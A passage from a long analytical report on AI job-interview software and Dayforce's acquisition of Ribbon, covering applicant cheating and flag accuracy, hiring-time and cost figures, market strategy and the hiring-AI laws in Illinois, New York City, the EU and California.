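| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | +28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | +27.2 points |
| A human will review a rejection on request | +15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +12.9 points |
| The system explains its decisions | +12.8 points |
| An independent body checks for bias | +6.8 points |

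People valued human review of rejections about as much whether the system made few mistakes or many. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants want a right to human review partly for its own sake, in which case a more accurate AI wouldn't replace it. The experiment measured stated preferences, which can differ from behaviour, and was about automated screening in general. But the finding fits two studies that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites, in which applicants reacted better to an employer when a manager reviewed the AI's rejections.

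It also fits PSG, where the AI could truthfully tell every applicant that a recruiter would review the interview. That would be false at an employer whose recruiters read only the top-ranked summaries.

### Is the alternative no interview at all?

Vendors respond to this by building on Ghahramani's point that human recruiters can't interview everyone. Greenhouse's *Why Voice AI is the most transformative technology to hit hiring* argues that without AI, most applicants get a résumé check and a standard rejection, so for them the AI doesn't replace a conversation with a human.

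The facts behind this reply are sound. Axios (2026) reported figures from the recruiting company Ashby showing that recruiters now process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes most of the rejections to AI filters. Some of the press criticism in autumn 2026 was about these rejections. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) also reports that job seekers would accept AI interviews if a human reviews them and the rules are clear.

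At micro1, AI interviews gave less experienced applicants a chance to show something that their résumés could not. When Aka and colleagues ranked applicants by AI score instead of résumé score, the third who rose most had 2.7 years of experience on average, and the third who fell most had 5.6.

But getting an interview does not mean having a realistic chance of a job. In micro1's second experiment, about 6,400 people completed the AI interview for 35 places on the recruiters' shortlist. At 35 minutes each, they spent some 3,700 hours in total, or more than 100 hours per place. Most of them would have been rejected after a résumé check too, but without spending any more time. Aka and colleagues accept this point, writing that AI interviews "move the cost of screening from firms to applicants".

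The same 6,400 people would have spent about 2,100 hours on Ribbon's typical 20-minute interviews, but only about 530 hours on five-minute ones. An employer that wants to hear from everyone could ask a few questions first and save the longer interview for people who still have a real chance.

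## Can applicants cheat, and can the software tell?

Some applicants cheat in AI interviews. Ribbon's integrity checks alert recruiters to signs of cheating, such as whispering in the background or long looks away from the screen. Neither Ribbon nor Dayforce has published how many cheaters these checks catch or how many honest applicants they flag. If few applicants cheat, even a fairly accurate check can flag more honest applicants than cheaters.

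### How common is cheating?

Applicants can cheat by exaggerating, for instance by claiming two years of warehouse work when they did three months. They can read out answers from a language model, prepared beforehand or generated during the call. They can also have someone else take the interview in their name, or use software that changes their face or voice, or that speaks for them.

Exaggeration is probably the most common form of cheating. At micro1, the AI interviewer rated about a fifth of applicants as unfamiliar with a required skill listed on their résumé. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey, 35% of recruiters said they had seen exaggerated résumés in the past year, according to FM magazine's *AI hiring saves time, but fraud risks are growing*. Recruiters can report only the exaggerations they notice.

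The most useful figure on AI-written answers comes from a survey reported by Prospects Luminate (2025), a British source on graduate careers, in which one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. The share who reported using it in interviews must be the same or lower, but some students may not have admitted it, and the tools have improved since.

Surveys of employers produce much more alarming numbers. The UK's Institute of Student Employers (ISE, 2026) found that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by students during selection, up from 78% in 2024. The most common forms were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and online assessments. The 92% is the share of employers that suspected or caught at least one applicant, not the share of applicants who cheated. These employers received an average of 141 applications per graduate job,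 and nearly half described the misconduct as occasional.

Interview software flags AI use at widely different rates. The Interview Guys' *The State of Hiring Fraud 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of 19,368 live interviews in which software flagged 38.5% of candidates for AI cheating. The interview company Sapia.ai flags fewer than 1% of its interviews as written entirely by AI, according to its press release *The Best Defence Against AI Interview Fraud Is an Interview Candidates Trust* (2026). Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since someone who used AI for one answer could count in the first figure but not the second. Both figures count software flags, not proven cheating.

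There are no comparably useful figures for stand-ins or synthetic faces. The job site Indeed warns employers that some candidates hire other people to do their interviews, and United Nations University warns of coaching through earpieces and "advanced deepfake avatars". The danger depends on the job. A fraudster who gets a remote engineering job may gain access to company systems without meeting a colleague, but a packer has to turn up at the warehouse, where a manager can check that she is the person in the recording.

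### What do Ribbon's checks look for?

Dayforce mentions unusual sound, gaze and response timing. Ribbon describes the signs in more detail on its help pages, and each of them can also have an innocent cause:

| Sign | Possible cheating | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another voice or whispering | Someone is supplying answers | A relative is talking in the next room |
| Computer-generated speech | Software is speaking for the applicant | A blind applicant is using a screen reader |
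| Long pause before an answer | Reading or typing | Thinking, translating, a stammer or a slow connection |
| Unusually quick answer | A prepared script | Practice with a common question |
| Speech that sounds read aloud, or a sudden change in vocabulary | Answers from a language model | Nerves, or a rehearsed phrase in a second language |
| Long or frequent looks away | Reading from another screen | Nerves, or a badly placed camera |

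The software can detect behaviour but can only infer the reason for it. Ribbon itself lists poor connections, thinking time, noisy surroundings and non-native speech as causes of false flags. *Detect candidate fraud in remote hiring*, by Resemble AI, which sells detection tools, also acknowledges that nervous answers may have a harmless explanation. Evidence on disability is thin, but the blog post *Hiring Teams Start Paying for Fraud Desks* (2026) lists assistive technology among the things that can make a genuine candidate look suspicious.

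Some of these causes affect the same people in every interview. An applicant who translates each question in her head, for example, will pause before every answer. An average error rate can hide how often such applicants are wrongly flagged. If a fifth of applicants were non-native speakers, a check that wrongly flagged 9% of them and 4% of everyone else would have an average error rate of 5%.

Ribbon's *Integrity and Cheat Detection* also advertises a check for answers that resemble AI-generated text. The software may report a risky email address, an invalid phone number, an inconsistent location or the use of a VPN, which hides where an internet connection comes from. Ribbon notes that a VPN or a location mismatch can be ordinary, especially for remote jobs.

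Even together, these checks would miss a lot of cheating. An applicant who exaggerates in her own words may show none of the signs, and the same is true of a stand-in who knows the work and speaks freely. Ribbon's help pages mention computer-generated speech but no check for a synthetic face. The gaze check needs video, which employers don't have to require. Applicants can also adapt. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of one-way AI interviews, quotes some who said they forced smiles or held eye contact because they assumed the software was watching, and steady eye contact might avoid a flag in Ribbon.

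### How often would a flag be right?

The answer depends on how many applicants cheat and how good the check is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply for jobs at a warehouse and 5% of them cheat. The check catches 80% of the cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants.

The check flags 40 of the 50 cheats. It also flags 5% of the 950 honest applicants, or about 48 people. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would therefore reject more honest applicants than cheats, even though the check clears 95% of honest applicants.

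With the same check and different amounts of cheating, the results would be:

| Applicants who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest applicants flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 40% | 320 | 30 | 91% |

So it matters a great deal whether the share of applicants who cheat is closer to 1% or to 40%, and the number of flags can't show which. In the analysis that The Interview Guys cite, the share flagged was 38.5%. A check that caught 80% of cheats but wrongly flagged 30% of honest applicants would flag that share even if only 17% were cheating.

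Ribbon advises recruiters to take flags more seriously when they come from several categories. If two checks were each as accurate as the one in the example and made their errors independently, both would flag only two or three of the 950 honest applicants, but 32 of the 50 cheats. Real checks are unlikely to be independent, though. A slow connection, for example, can both distort the sound and lengthen the pauses, so an honest applicant may be flagged twice for the same problem.

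If cheating raises scores, flags near the top of the ranking also deserve more attention. Suppose 25 of the 100 highest-scoring applicants cheated. The same check would flag 20 of them and about four honest people, so most flags in that group would be right.

### What should an employer do with a flag?

An employer should treat a flag as a reason to find out more. Ribbon lets the recruiter jump to the flagged moment, read the transcript around it and mark the applicant as "Looks genuine" or "Suspicious". A saved review overrides the automatic flag. But the review is optional, so a recruiter can leave the flag beside an applicant's name without checking it.

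A recruiter can settle some cases by watching the recording, such as when a child wandered into view, but it won't always explain a six-second pause. A short call about the same topic is a better test, because the recruiter can ask the applicant to explain the answer again and add detail. In the first example, ten-minute calls to all 88 flagged applicants would take less than 15 hours. The employer could save most of that time by calling only those it would otherwise advance.

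The recruiter should ask about facts rather than rely on a feeling that something is off. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had taken for AI. That figure counts recruiters who have ever made the mistake and doesn't show how often they make it, but it is a reason not to replace a doubtful flag with a hunch that is just as doubtful.

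Sova, another assessment company, recommends in *Understanding Our Detection Measures* that employers record the reasons for each decision, apply the same standards to everyone and consult legal or HR staff before deciding against an applicant. It also suggests using a different form of assessment in a monitored setting. A suspect answer, like the incomplete ones Alsayed studied, is a reason to gather more evidence before deciding.

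Employers can prevent some disputes by telling applicants what they allow. An applicant may think a page of notes is ordinary preparation, while the recruiter thinks it is a script. According to ISE, 82% of employers now give students guidance on acceptable uses of AI, up from 55% in 2025.

### Are AI ratings easier to fool than human ones?

One study suggests that AI evaluators are easier to fool than human ones, at least when applicants exaggerate. Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers who recorded one-way interviews. UGA Today's *Interviewing with AI?*, the university's account of the study, reports that applicants exaggerated considerably more when they knew AI would evaluate them. The AI tool scored those who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, while human evaluators generally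 marked the exaggerators down.

UGA Today concludes that AI rating systems can't tell when candidates exaggerate. That claim is too broad, because the test covered only one tool in one-way interviews. But the result is plausible for a system like Ribbon's, because a language model that scores a transcript has no independent record of what the applicant has done. If she says she packed orders for two years, the model will score her as having that experience.

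Software built for the purpose might do better. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) describes models that used applicants' facial expressions and head movements to look for exaggeration and, according to the paper's full title, did so "Much More Correctly Than Human Interviewers". The researchers compared the models' judgements of recorded interviews with 121 applicants against what the applicants admitted in a questionnaire. The sample is small, and someone who lies in an interview may also lie in the questionnaire. The result doesn't conflict with Lakhiwal's, because his team tested a tool that rated applicants for a job, while these models only had to detect how applicants presented themselves. Ribbon hasn't announced a comparable detector.

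Human judgement is not a dependable alternative. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* describes people's accuracy in detecting deceptive self-presentation as limited. Lakhiwal's evaluators may have been unusually good at detecting deception, or the exaggerations may have been unusually obvious.

Applicants can also change how they come across without lying. PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) describes research in which people first described themselves honestly and, days later, completed a simulated job application. Those who expected a machine to assess them gave a sharply different account of themselves in the application. The researchers also simulated selection with a strict cut-off for logical thinking, and more than a quarter of the people who met it under machine assessment would have missed it under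 human assessment.

Lakhiwal's team also found that disclosing the AI's criteria could remedy this. They told one group that AI would evaluate their videos and explained what it looked for, including keywords, facial expressions and qualities such as teamwork. This group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator. Employers often fear that such explanations will help applicants game the system, and Lakhiwal acknowledges that some research supports this fear. A warehouse could tell applicants that the AI will ask about experience, availability and safety, and that smiling won't affect their score.

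### Do follow-up questions help?

Ribbon lists adaptive follow-up questions among its integrity features but has published no test of whether they reduce cheating. The idea is reasonable, because an applicant can prepare an answer to "Tell me about your last job" but can't easily script a reply to a question that depends on what she has just said. If she claims to have packed orders for two years, the AI could ask how she dealt with a damaged order, then what she did when the replacement was out of stock. Someone who has done the work should find these questions easy.

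Follow-up questions are less effective against help that arrives during the interview. SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time* (2026), from an American association for HR professionals, mentions "in-call response generators", which produce answers live. Such a tool can answer a follow-up as easily as an opening question, and can make up a story about a damaged order. The applicant may pause while she waits for the text, but an honest applicant may also pause while trying to remember.

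Follow-up questions work better when the employer can check the answers. The AI could ask which shifts the applicant worked and who supervised her, and the recruiter could later confirm this with the former employer. The recruiter would need to find the contact details independently, since 51% of recruiters in the Greenhouse survey had come across fake references.

Some employers are adding tests that are harder to pass with hidden help. The Next Web reports a move towards live technical walk-throughs, scenario challenges and role play. For a packing job, an employer could ask applicants to spend a few minutes on site packing and taping a box from a list of items.

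## What do Dayforce and its customers stand to gain?

An AI interviewer takes over a recruiter's calls but creates other work, such as reading transcripts and following up on integrity flags. Employers with many applicants and expensive recruiters can still save money, but saving time is harder. At PSG, the AI interviewer contacted successful applicants sooner than recruiters did, yet its applicants started work about three days later than the recruiters' applicants. Dayforce gets a product it can sell to the thousands of employers that already use its software.

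### How much work is there to save?

Ashby's figure of about 291 applications per hire is nearly three times the level of early 2021. *Humanly acquires CareerArc, adding recruitment marketing to its AI hiring tools* (Stan, 2026) cites a survey by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley in which a quarter of employers said rising application numbers were slowing their screening.

At PSG, 43 of the 131 recruiters handled 90% of the applications in the experiment, or roughly 1,400 each over three months. That is about 21 per working day. If a recruiter had interviewed all of those applicants for 15 minutes each, the calls alone would have taken more than five hours a day. Their actual workload was lighter because the AI held most of the interviews and some applicants never answered the phone.

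Recruiters who receive too many applications stop considering each one properly. In micro1's first experiment, no recruiter had more than 266 candidates, few enough to look at in detail. In the second, a recruiter received thousands of applications, and Aka and colleagues write that filtering by rules of thumb was unavoidable. An employer in that position may prefer to use any time it saves to read applications more carefully rather than cut its recruiting team.

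### Faster interviews, slower hiring

Jabarian and Henkel measured how long each stage took for people who applied to PSG online and went on to start the job. The table gives the median number of days, with the average in brackets:

| Stage | Human recruiter | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Application to first attempt at an interview | 0.51 (1.93) | 0.32 (0.56) |
| First attempt to job offer | 2.58 (6.14) | 6.69 (11.46) |
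| Offer to first day of work | 12.00 (11.59) | 12.00 (12.69) |
| Whole process | 19.00 (19.67) | 22.00 (24.71) |

At the median, the AI interviewer saved between four and five hours at the first stage, but PSG then took four days longer to make an offer. The three-day difference in the length of the whole process narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance, but the delay before the offer is much less likely to be.

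Jabarian and Henkel attribute the delay to a shift in the wait, from the interview to the recruiter's review. The AI could interview people at any hour, but a recruiter still had to review every interview before making an offer. Recruiters who have just interviewed someone already know most of what they need, but after an AI-led interview they must first read the transcript or listen to the recording.

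Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warehouse's AI interviewer completes 60 interviews a day and its recruiter has seven hours a day to review them. At ten minutes each, she can review 42, which leaves 18 unreviewed. By the end of a five-day week she has a backlog of 90, more than two days' work. A faster AI interviewer would not help, because interviews are already waiting for her.

Slow reviews may not explain the whole delay at PSG. The second stage began with the first attempt at an interview, so it also included any repeat calls and the half-hour test applicants took afterwards. An AI that calls within hours of an application may catch more people at a bad time. The figures also leave out anyone who gave up while waiting for an offer, although the AI group still produced more job starts overall.

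Ghahramani's figures for LAZ Parking cover only the wait for an interview. PSG also shortened that wait but took longer to hire. An employer that wants to know whether Ribbon speeds up hiring should count the days from application to first shift.

Automatic scoring might shorten the wait for the applicants recruiters are most likely to hire. PSG's software gave no scores, so its recruiters had no quick way to tell which interviews to review first. Ribbon's ranking could put the strongest applicants first. Recruiters would have just as much to review, and the other applicants would wait longer.

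Scores could also reduce the work itself. If the warehouse's recruiter needed only four minutes for each of the 30 clearest cases and ten for each of the rest, she would finish all 60 in seven hours and the backlog would stop growing. This is an inference from how queues work, and the PSG experiment can't show how much time scores would save in practice. She would also be looking less closely at half of the applicants to save that time, which makes wrong scores harder to catch.

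### When does an AI interviewer pay for itself?

An employer that switches to AI interviews usually pays something to set up the system and then saves a little on each interview. Call the set-up cost F, the cost of a human-led interview cH and the cost of an AI-led one cAI. After n interviews, the employer has spent F + n × cAI with the AI and would have spent n × cH without it. The two are equal at the break-even number:

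n* = F / (cH − cAI)

Jabarian and Henkel calculated this for a set-up cost of $10,000. Their human cost includes the recruiter's time and a share of supervision, training and office expenses. They started from PSG's own estimates and reduced them by a third, to avoid overstating the savings. For the AI, they started from the $0.08 a minute that ElevenLabs, a voice software company, charged in August 2025. PSG's AI interviews had a median length of 9.6 minutes, which makes about $0.77 each, and they raised this to allow for other expenses. The results vary enormously:

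| Cost of a human-led interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 (low wages, as in the Philippines) | 8,475 | 23,810 | Never |
| $3.50 (middling wages) | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 (high wages) | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

When wages are high and the AI is cheap, the employer saves $5.07 per interview and recovers its $10,000 after 1,972 interviews. If it saves only $0.42 per interview, it needs 23,810 interviews to recover that amount.

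Failed calls push these numbers up, because a recruiter then has to repeat the interview. If a share φ of AI interviews fails, each one costs cAI + φ × cH on average, and the break-even number becomes:

n* = F / (cH − cAI − φ × cH)

About 7% of PSG's AI interviews had technical difficulties. If all of those needed repeating, the number of interviews needed to break even would rise only from 1,972 to 2,163 in the best case, but from 23,810 to about 40,600 with a saving of $0.42 per interview. Jabarian and Henkel used a failure rate of 5%, which they assumed PSG's vendor would reach after a year, and got break-even points of 2,105 and 33,333 interviews. They also considered a deliberately pessimistic rate of 25% for the first month, at which the employer with the $0.42 saving would lose money on every interview.

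The calculation also leaves out the extra time recruiters need to review an interview they did not conduct. If that time cost $0.50 per interview, the best case would still break even after about 2,200 interviews, but an employer that pays low wages would lose its $0.42 saving.

### What would Ribbon cost?

Ribbon publishes prices for its smaller plans. In mid-2026, Ribbon's *Pricing that grows with you* listed a Business plan at $999 a month, with further interviews at $3 each. The page gave the plan's allowance as 500 interviews in one place and 750 in another, so a customer should confirm which applies. It also listed connections to applicant tracking systems under the Business plan in one place and under the Enterprise plan in another. Enterprise customers negotiate their prices, and Dayforce has not said what it will charge after the acquisition.

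Ribbon charges $3 per interview, close to the cost of Jabarian and Henkel's most expensive AI. At that price, an employer with PSG's Philippine labour costs would lose money on each interview, while a high-wage employer that spends $6.37 on a human-led interview would save $3.37. For the high-wage employer, the $999 monthly plan, which lists no set-up fee, would pay for itself once it replaced 157 human-led interviews in a month.

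Ribbon also says that customers pay only for successful interviews. An employer would then pay for the repeat of a failed call but not for the failed call itself, which makes failures cheaper than in Jabarian and Henkel's formula. How much this saves depends on whether a call that breaks off halfway counts as successful.

The comparison changes if the employer would never have interviewed everyone. For the warehouse with 600 applicants for 50 jobs, Ribbon would charge $999 for the first 500 interviews and $300 for the other 100, or $1,299 in total. Having recruiters interview all 600 at $6.37 each would cost $3,822. But without AI, the warehouse might interview only the 150 people with the most suitable applications, for about $956. Ribbon would then cost about $340 more and provide 450 more interviews. Whether that is a good purchase depends on how many strong packers were among those 450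 applicants.

The AI interviews also take more of applicants' time in total. If every interview takes 20 minutes, the 150 calls use 50 hours of recruiters' time and 50 hours of applicants' time. The 600 AI interviews use 200 hours of applicants' time. The warehouse's recruiters save 50 hours, minus the time they spend on reviews, while applicants spend 150 hours more competing for the same 50 jobs. That extra time costs the employer money only indirectly, if good applicants drop out.

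The saving per new worker is modest. At PSG's rates, an employer needs about 18 applicants for each person who starts work after human-led interviews and 15 after AI-led ones. Interviewing all of them would cost about $113 per new worker with recruiters, at $6.37 an interview, and $45 with the AI, at $3 an interview. The $68 difference is less than a day's pay at $15 an hour. Leaving a job empty for three more days or losing a worker who has just finished training could easily cost more. The effect on the speed and quality of hiring therefore matters more than the price of an interview.

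### Why would Dayforce want to own an interviewer?

Dayforce could have offered its customers an AI interviewer through a partnership. It partnered with WorkWhile, a platform for hourly labour, in June 2026 (WorkWhile, 2026). Buying Ribbon costs more and makes Dayforce responsible for the product, so the company presumably expects benefits a partner could not provide. Dayforce has said publicly only that the purchase speeds up its plans for agentic recruiting and adds capabilities its customers can use, so the reasons below are inferences from its market position.

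Dayforce can sell Ribbon's interviewer to far more customers than Ribbon could. It claims thousands of customers, while Ribbon claims hundreds, and a company that already runs its payroll on Dayforce is easier to sell to than a new customer. The direct income would still be small. If 1,000 Dayforce customers each paid $999 a month, the total would be about $12 million a year, less than 1% of Dayforce's 2024 revenue. The interviewer is probably worth more as a reason for companies to choose Dayforce over a competitor, or to stay with it.

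Dayforce and its customers could also benefit from having the data in one system. If an applicant tells the AI that she can work nights, a combined product could pass her answer to the shift-planning software without anyone retyping it. Dayforce's software also records which shifts are short of staff, so it could prompt a recruiter to contact suitable past applicants before a gap becomes serious. Dayforce has not announced either feature. Sharing data this way can also spread errors, since a transcription mistake in the interview might end up in the shift plan.

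Owning its interviewer also means Dayforce has fewer connections to other companies' products to maintain. When two companies' products exchange data, an update to either can break the connection, and the customer may have to find out which company should fix it. A customer of the combined product would have one supplier to call. However, the customer would also find it harder to switch to a better interviewer while keeping Dayforce's payroll, which benefits Dayforce but may not help the customer.

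Private equity ownership probably strengthens these motives. Thoma Bravo, a software-focused investment firm, will presumably want to sell Dayforce one day for more than the $12.3 billion it paid. Selling more products to existing customers is a common way to make a software company more valuable. Thoma Bravo may also want to keep costs down, which could limit how much Dayforce spends on developing Ribbon.

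Ribbon also had reasons to sell. Maurer (2026), in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers*, describes these products as one of the fastest-growing categories in workplace technology, and competition has made them cheap. Hyring's *Employer plans* lists AI video interviews at $5 each for small orders and $1 each for orders of 10,000 or more, with phone screening at half those prices. At ElevenLabs' rate of $0.08 a minute, the voice software for a 20-minute interview would cost $1.60. Ribbon may pay much less, but a company that sells little besides interviews has few other sources of income if prices keep falling.

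### What did Dayforce already have?

Dayforce already sold recruiting software, and in 2021, when it was still called Ceridian, it bought Ideal, another Toronto company, whose AI software screened and ranked applicants. Screening tools like Ideal's work mainly with information the employer already has, such as résumés. Ribbon's interviewer collects new information by questioning applicants, so the purchase fills a gap even if Ideal's technology works well.

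Dayforce's announcement of the Ribbon deal does not mention Ideal, and it is unclear how Ribbon and Ideal would work together. An applicant could get one score for her résumé and another for her interview, and the two can conflict, as they did at micro1. A Dayforce customer would need to know which score determines an applicant's rank.

### Which other companies have made similar deals?

Workday's August 2025 agreement to buy Paradox is the closest parallel. Both buyers sell large personnel systems, and both chose a specialist in hiring frontline workers, such as those in shops, warehouses and restaurants. Paradox's software chats with applicants, screens them and schedules their interviews. Workday has since built it into its own products, and markets its *Conversational ATS* as covering frontline hiring from first contact to onboarding.

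SAP, the German business software company, also agreed to buy SmartRecruiters that month. This was a broader purchase because SmartRecruiters sells a full recruiting system, whereas Ribbon and Paradox are best known for their conversations with applicants. Dayforce is following these larger competitors by more than a year. In October 2026, ten days before the Ribbon announcement, Whiting (2026) reported in *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup* that Workday had also launched AI agents for personnel, payroll and finance.

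Stan reported on 14 October 2026 that Humanly had bought CareerArc, which had 13 staff and makes software for advertising jobs on social media. Humanly specializes in automated screening and interviews, and has 50 employees and more than 120 customers. The purchase was its fifth since 2025, and like Dayforce, it did not disclose the price. Humanly's reason for buying was different from Dayforce's. It appears to be broadening its product through acquisitions so that it can compete without belonging to a large software company. Ribbon would have found that harder, with $8.2 million in funding compared with Humanly's $52 million.

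Companies outside personnel software are entering the market too. Zoom offers BrightHire Screen, an AI interviewer that asks every applicant the same structured questions and scores the answers with the employer's rubric. These deals make Dayforce's purchase look as defensive as it is ambitious. If employers come to expect an AI interviewer in their recruiting software, owning Ribbon will help Dayforce keep up but won't set it apart.

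### Will Ribbon keep working with rival systems?

Many of Ribbon's existing customers could lose from the acquisition if they use other companies' recruiting software. Ribbon's *AI Interviewer for Workday* and *AI Interviewer for Greenhouse* describe connections that add a note with the interview results to the applicant's record. Ribbon's *AI Interviewer for UKG* describes the same kind of connection for users of UKG, which competes directly with Dayforce because it sells software for managing frontline and hourly staff. Ribbon has also built a connector that lets an employer's AI agents read data from Workday's recruiting system and write results back to it.

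Dayforce has not announced any plan to end these connections, and it has good reasons to keep them. They bring in revenue and give Dayforce a way to reach employers that use a competitor's system. But Dayforce also has a reason to release new features in its own product first. A Workday customer might keep a working AI interviewer but find after a year or two that Dayforce's customers have a better one.

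Dayforce's rivals Workday and Greenhouse could give their own tools better access to their systems than they give a product owned by Dayforce. Workday owns Paradox, and Greenhouse itself promotes voice AI interviews. Employers might also hesitate to let a competitor of their main software supplier handle their applicants' data, even if their contract allows it.

Dayforce seems more likely to neglect Ribbon's connections to other companies' software than to cut them off suddenly. Ribbon had a very small team in 2025. Unless Dayforce adds staff, the same engineers may have to rebuild the interviewer inside Dayforce's software while maintaining connections to some 45 other systems. If Workday changed its software meanwhile, a repair that once took Ribbon a day might take weeks, and recruiters would have to copy interview results into Workday by hand until it was finished. The risk grows if key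 people leave after the sale, as often happens when a large company buys a start-up.

An employer that later drops Ribbon would keep the notes already in its own system, including the transcripts and scores. It could lose the recordings, because the notes contain only a link to them. If that link leads to Ribbon's servers, it may stop working when the account closes, and the employer could no longer check a disputed transcript against what the applicant said. Customers can avoid this by downloading the recordings they need before they leave, or by agreeing a notice period with Dayforce now.

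## What does the law require when AI interviews applicants?

Employers can legally use AI interviewers in Ontario, Illinois and the European Union, but they must tell applicants about the software. Some places also require consent, bias tests or records. Discrimination law applies whether a person or a program screens applicants. A long-running American lawsuit against Workday may make software suppliers, as well as employers, liable for discrimination.

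Two of the broadest sets of rules had not yet taken effect in December 2026:

| Law | Main duty for an employer or supplier | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Get a written release before collecting voiceprints or face scans | 2008 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Limit decisions made by software alone | May 2018 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Explain the AI and get consent | January 2020 |
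| New York City Local Law 144 | Commission a yearly bias audit | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| EU AI Act, emotion ban | Do not infer emotions from faces or voices at work | February 2025 |
| California employment regulations | Keep data from automated systems for four years | October 2025 |
| Ontario Employment Standards Act, AI rule | Disclose AI in the job posting | January 2026 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Give notice and avoid discriminatory effects | January 2026 |
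| EU AI Act, transparency rules | Tell people that they are talking to an AI | August 2026 |
| Colorado S.B. 26-189 | Give notice and offer human review | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, recruitment duties | Manage risks, document the system and oversee its use | December 2027 |

### Disclosure and consent

Ontario requires the least of employers. An employer with at least 25 employees must state in a public job posting that it uses AI to screen, assess or select applicants. One sentence is enough, and the employer doesn't have to name the supplier, explain the scoring or ask for consent. The rule doesn't apply if a recruiter uses Ribbon's search to invite a past applicant to a job the employer never advertised.

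Ontario employers must also tell interviewees within 45 days whether they have made a hiring decision. The rule excludes preliminary screening, so it may not cover an AI interview used only to choose who meets a manager.

Illinois requires more of employers that ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must tell applicants that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what kinds of characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. It can't use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. If an applicant asks, the employer has 30 days to delete the video and tell anyone else with a copy to do the same. An employer that relies only on the AI's analysis to choose people for in-person interviews must also report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it does and doesn't choose.

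The Illinois legislature wrote this act in 2019 with one-way recorded interviews in mind, and it is debatable whether the act covers a two-way interview that software scores from a transcript. It probably doesn't cover an interview without a camera. If the camera is on and the software checks the applicant's gaze, complying is safer. An employer using Ribbon would need to switch on the optional consent screen and make sure its text explains enough to meet the act's requirements. The newer amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act requires employers to give notice whenever they use AI in hiring, with or without video.

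In the EU, the supplier must design the interviewer so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Stan notes that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Compliance need not be difficult, since PSG's AI interviewer already said at the start of each call that it was an AI.

### Voices, faces and emotions

The Illinois biometric law is probably the most expensive to break. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must say in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and the person must sign a release, which can be electronic. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. Applicants can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. Since a 2024 amendment, each person can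 recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. A retailer that negligently scanned the faces of 2,000 Chicago applicants without signed releases could still owe $2 million.

A voiceprint is a pattern that can identify a speaker, and an ordinary sound recording is not automatically one. An interviewer that only turns speech into text may therefore fall outside the law. Integrity checks are riskier because software that follows an applicant's gaze or listens for a second voice may work by measuring a face or a voice. Employers in Illinois should ask Ribbon exactly what these checks measure, and switch them off if the answer is unclear.

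The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, but not from written text. It therefore probably doesn't cover Ribbon's default score for enthusiasm, because the software works from a transcript. It probably would cover the score if a later version inferred enthusiasm from the applicant's voice. Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

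### Bias audits and records

New York City requires an independent auditor to test certain hiring tools within the year before their use. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool after publishing a poor result.

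The law is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it applies only if a tool's score replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, a score substantially assists judgement if it outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore decide that it doesn't need an audit if its recruiters consider the score along with everything else, though this would be much harder to argue if it rejected everyone below a certain rank.

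Enforcement has been weak. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), which also cites a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. In an earlier check of 391 employers, Lucas Wright and colleagues found published bias audits at only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools or may have judged themselves exempt, and an outsider can't tell which.

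Under California's civil rights regulations, a court hearing an applicant's lawsuit can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't require an audit, but employers must keep data from automated decision systems for four years, twice as long as Ribbon typically keeps recordings and transcripts. A customer in California would therefore need to arrange longer storage or export the data. Under the regulations, a tool that measures reaction time or analyses facial expressions or tone of voice may also discriminate against people with disabilities.

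### Decisions made by software alone

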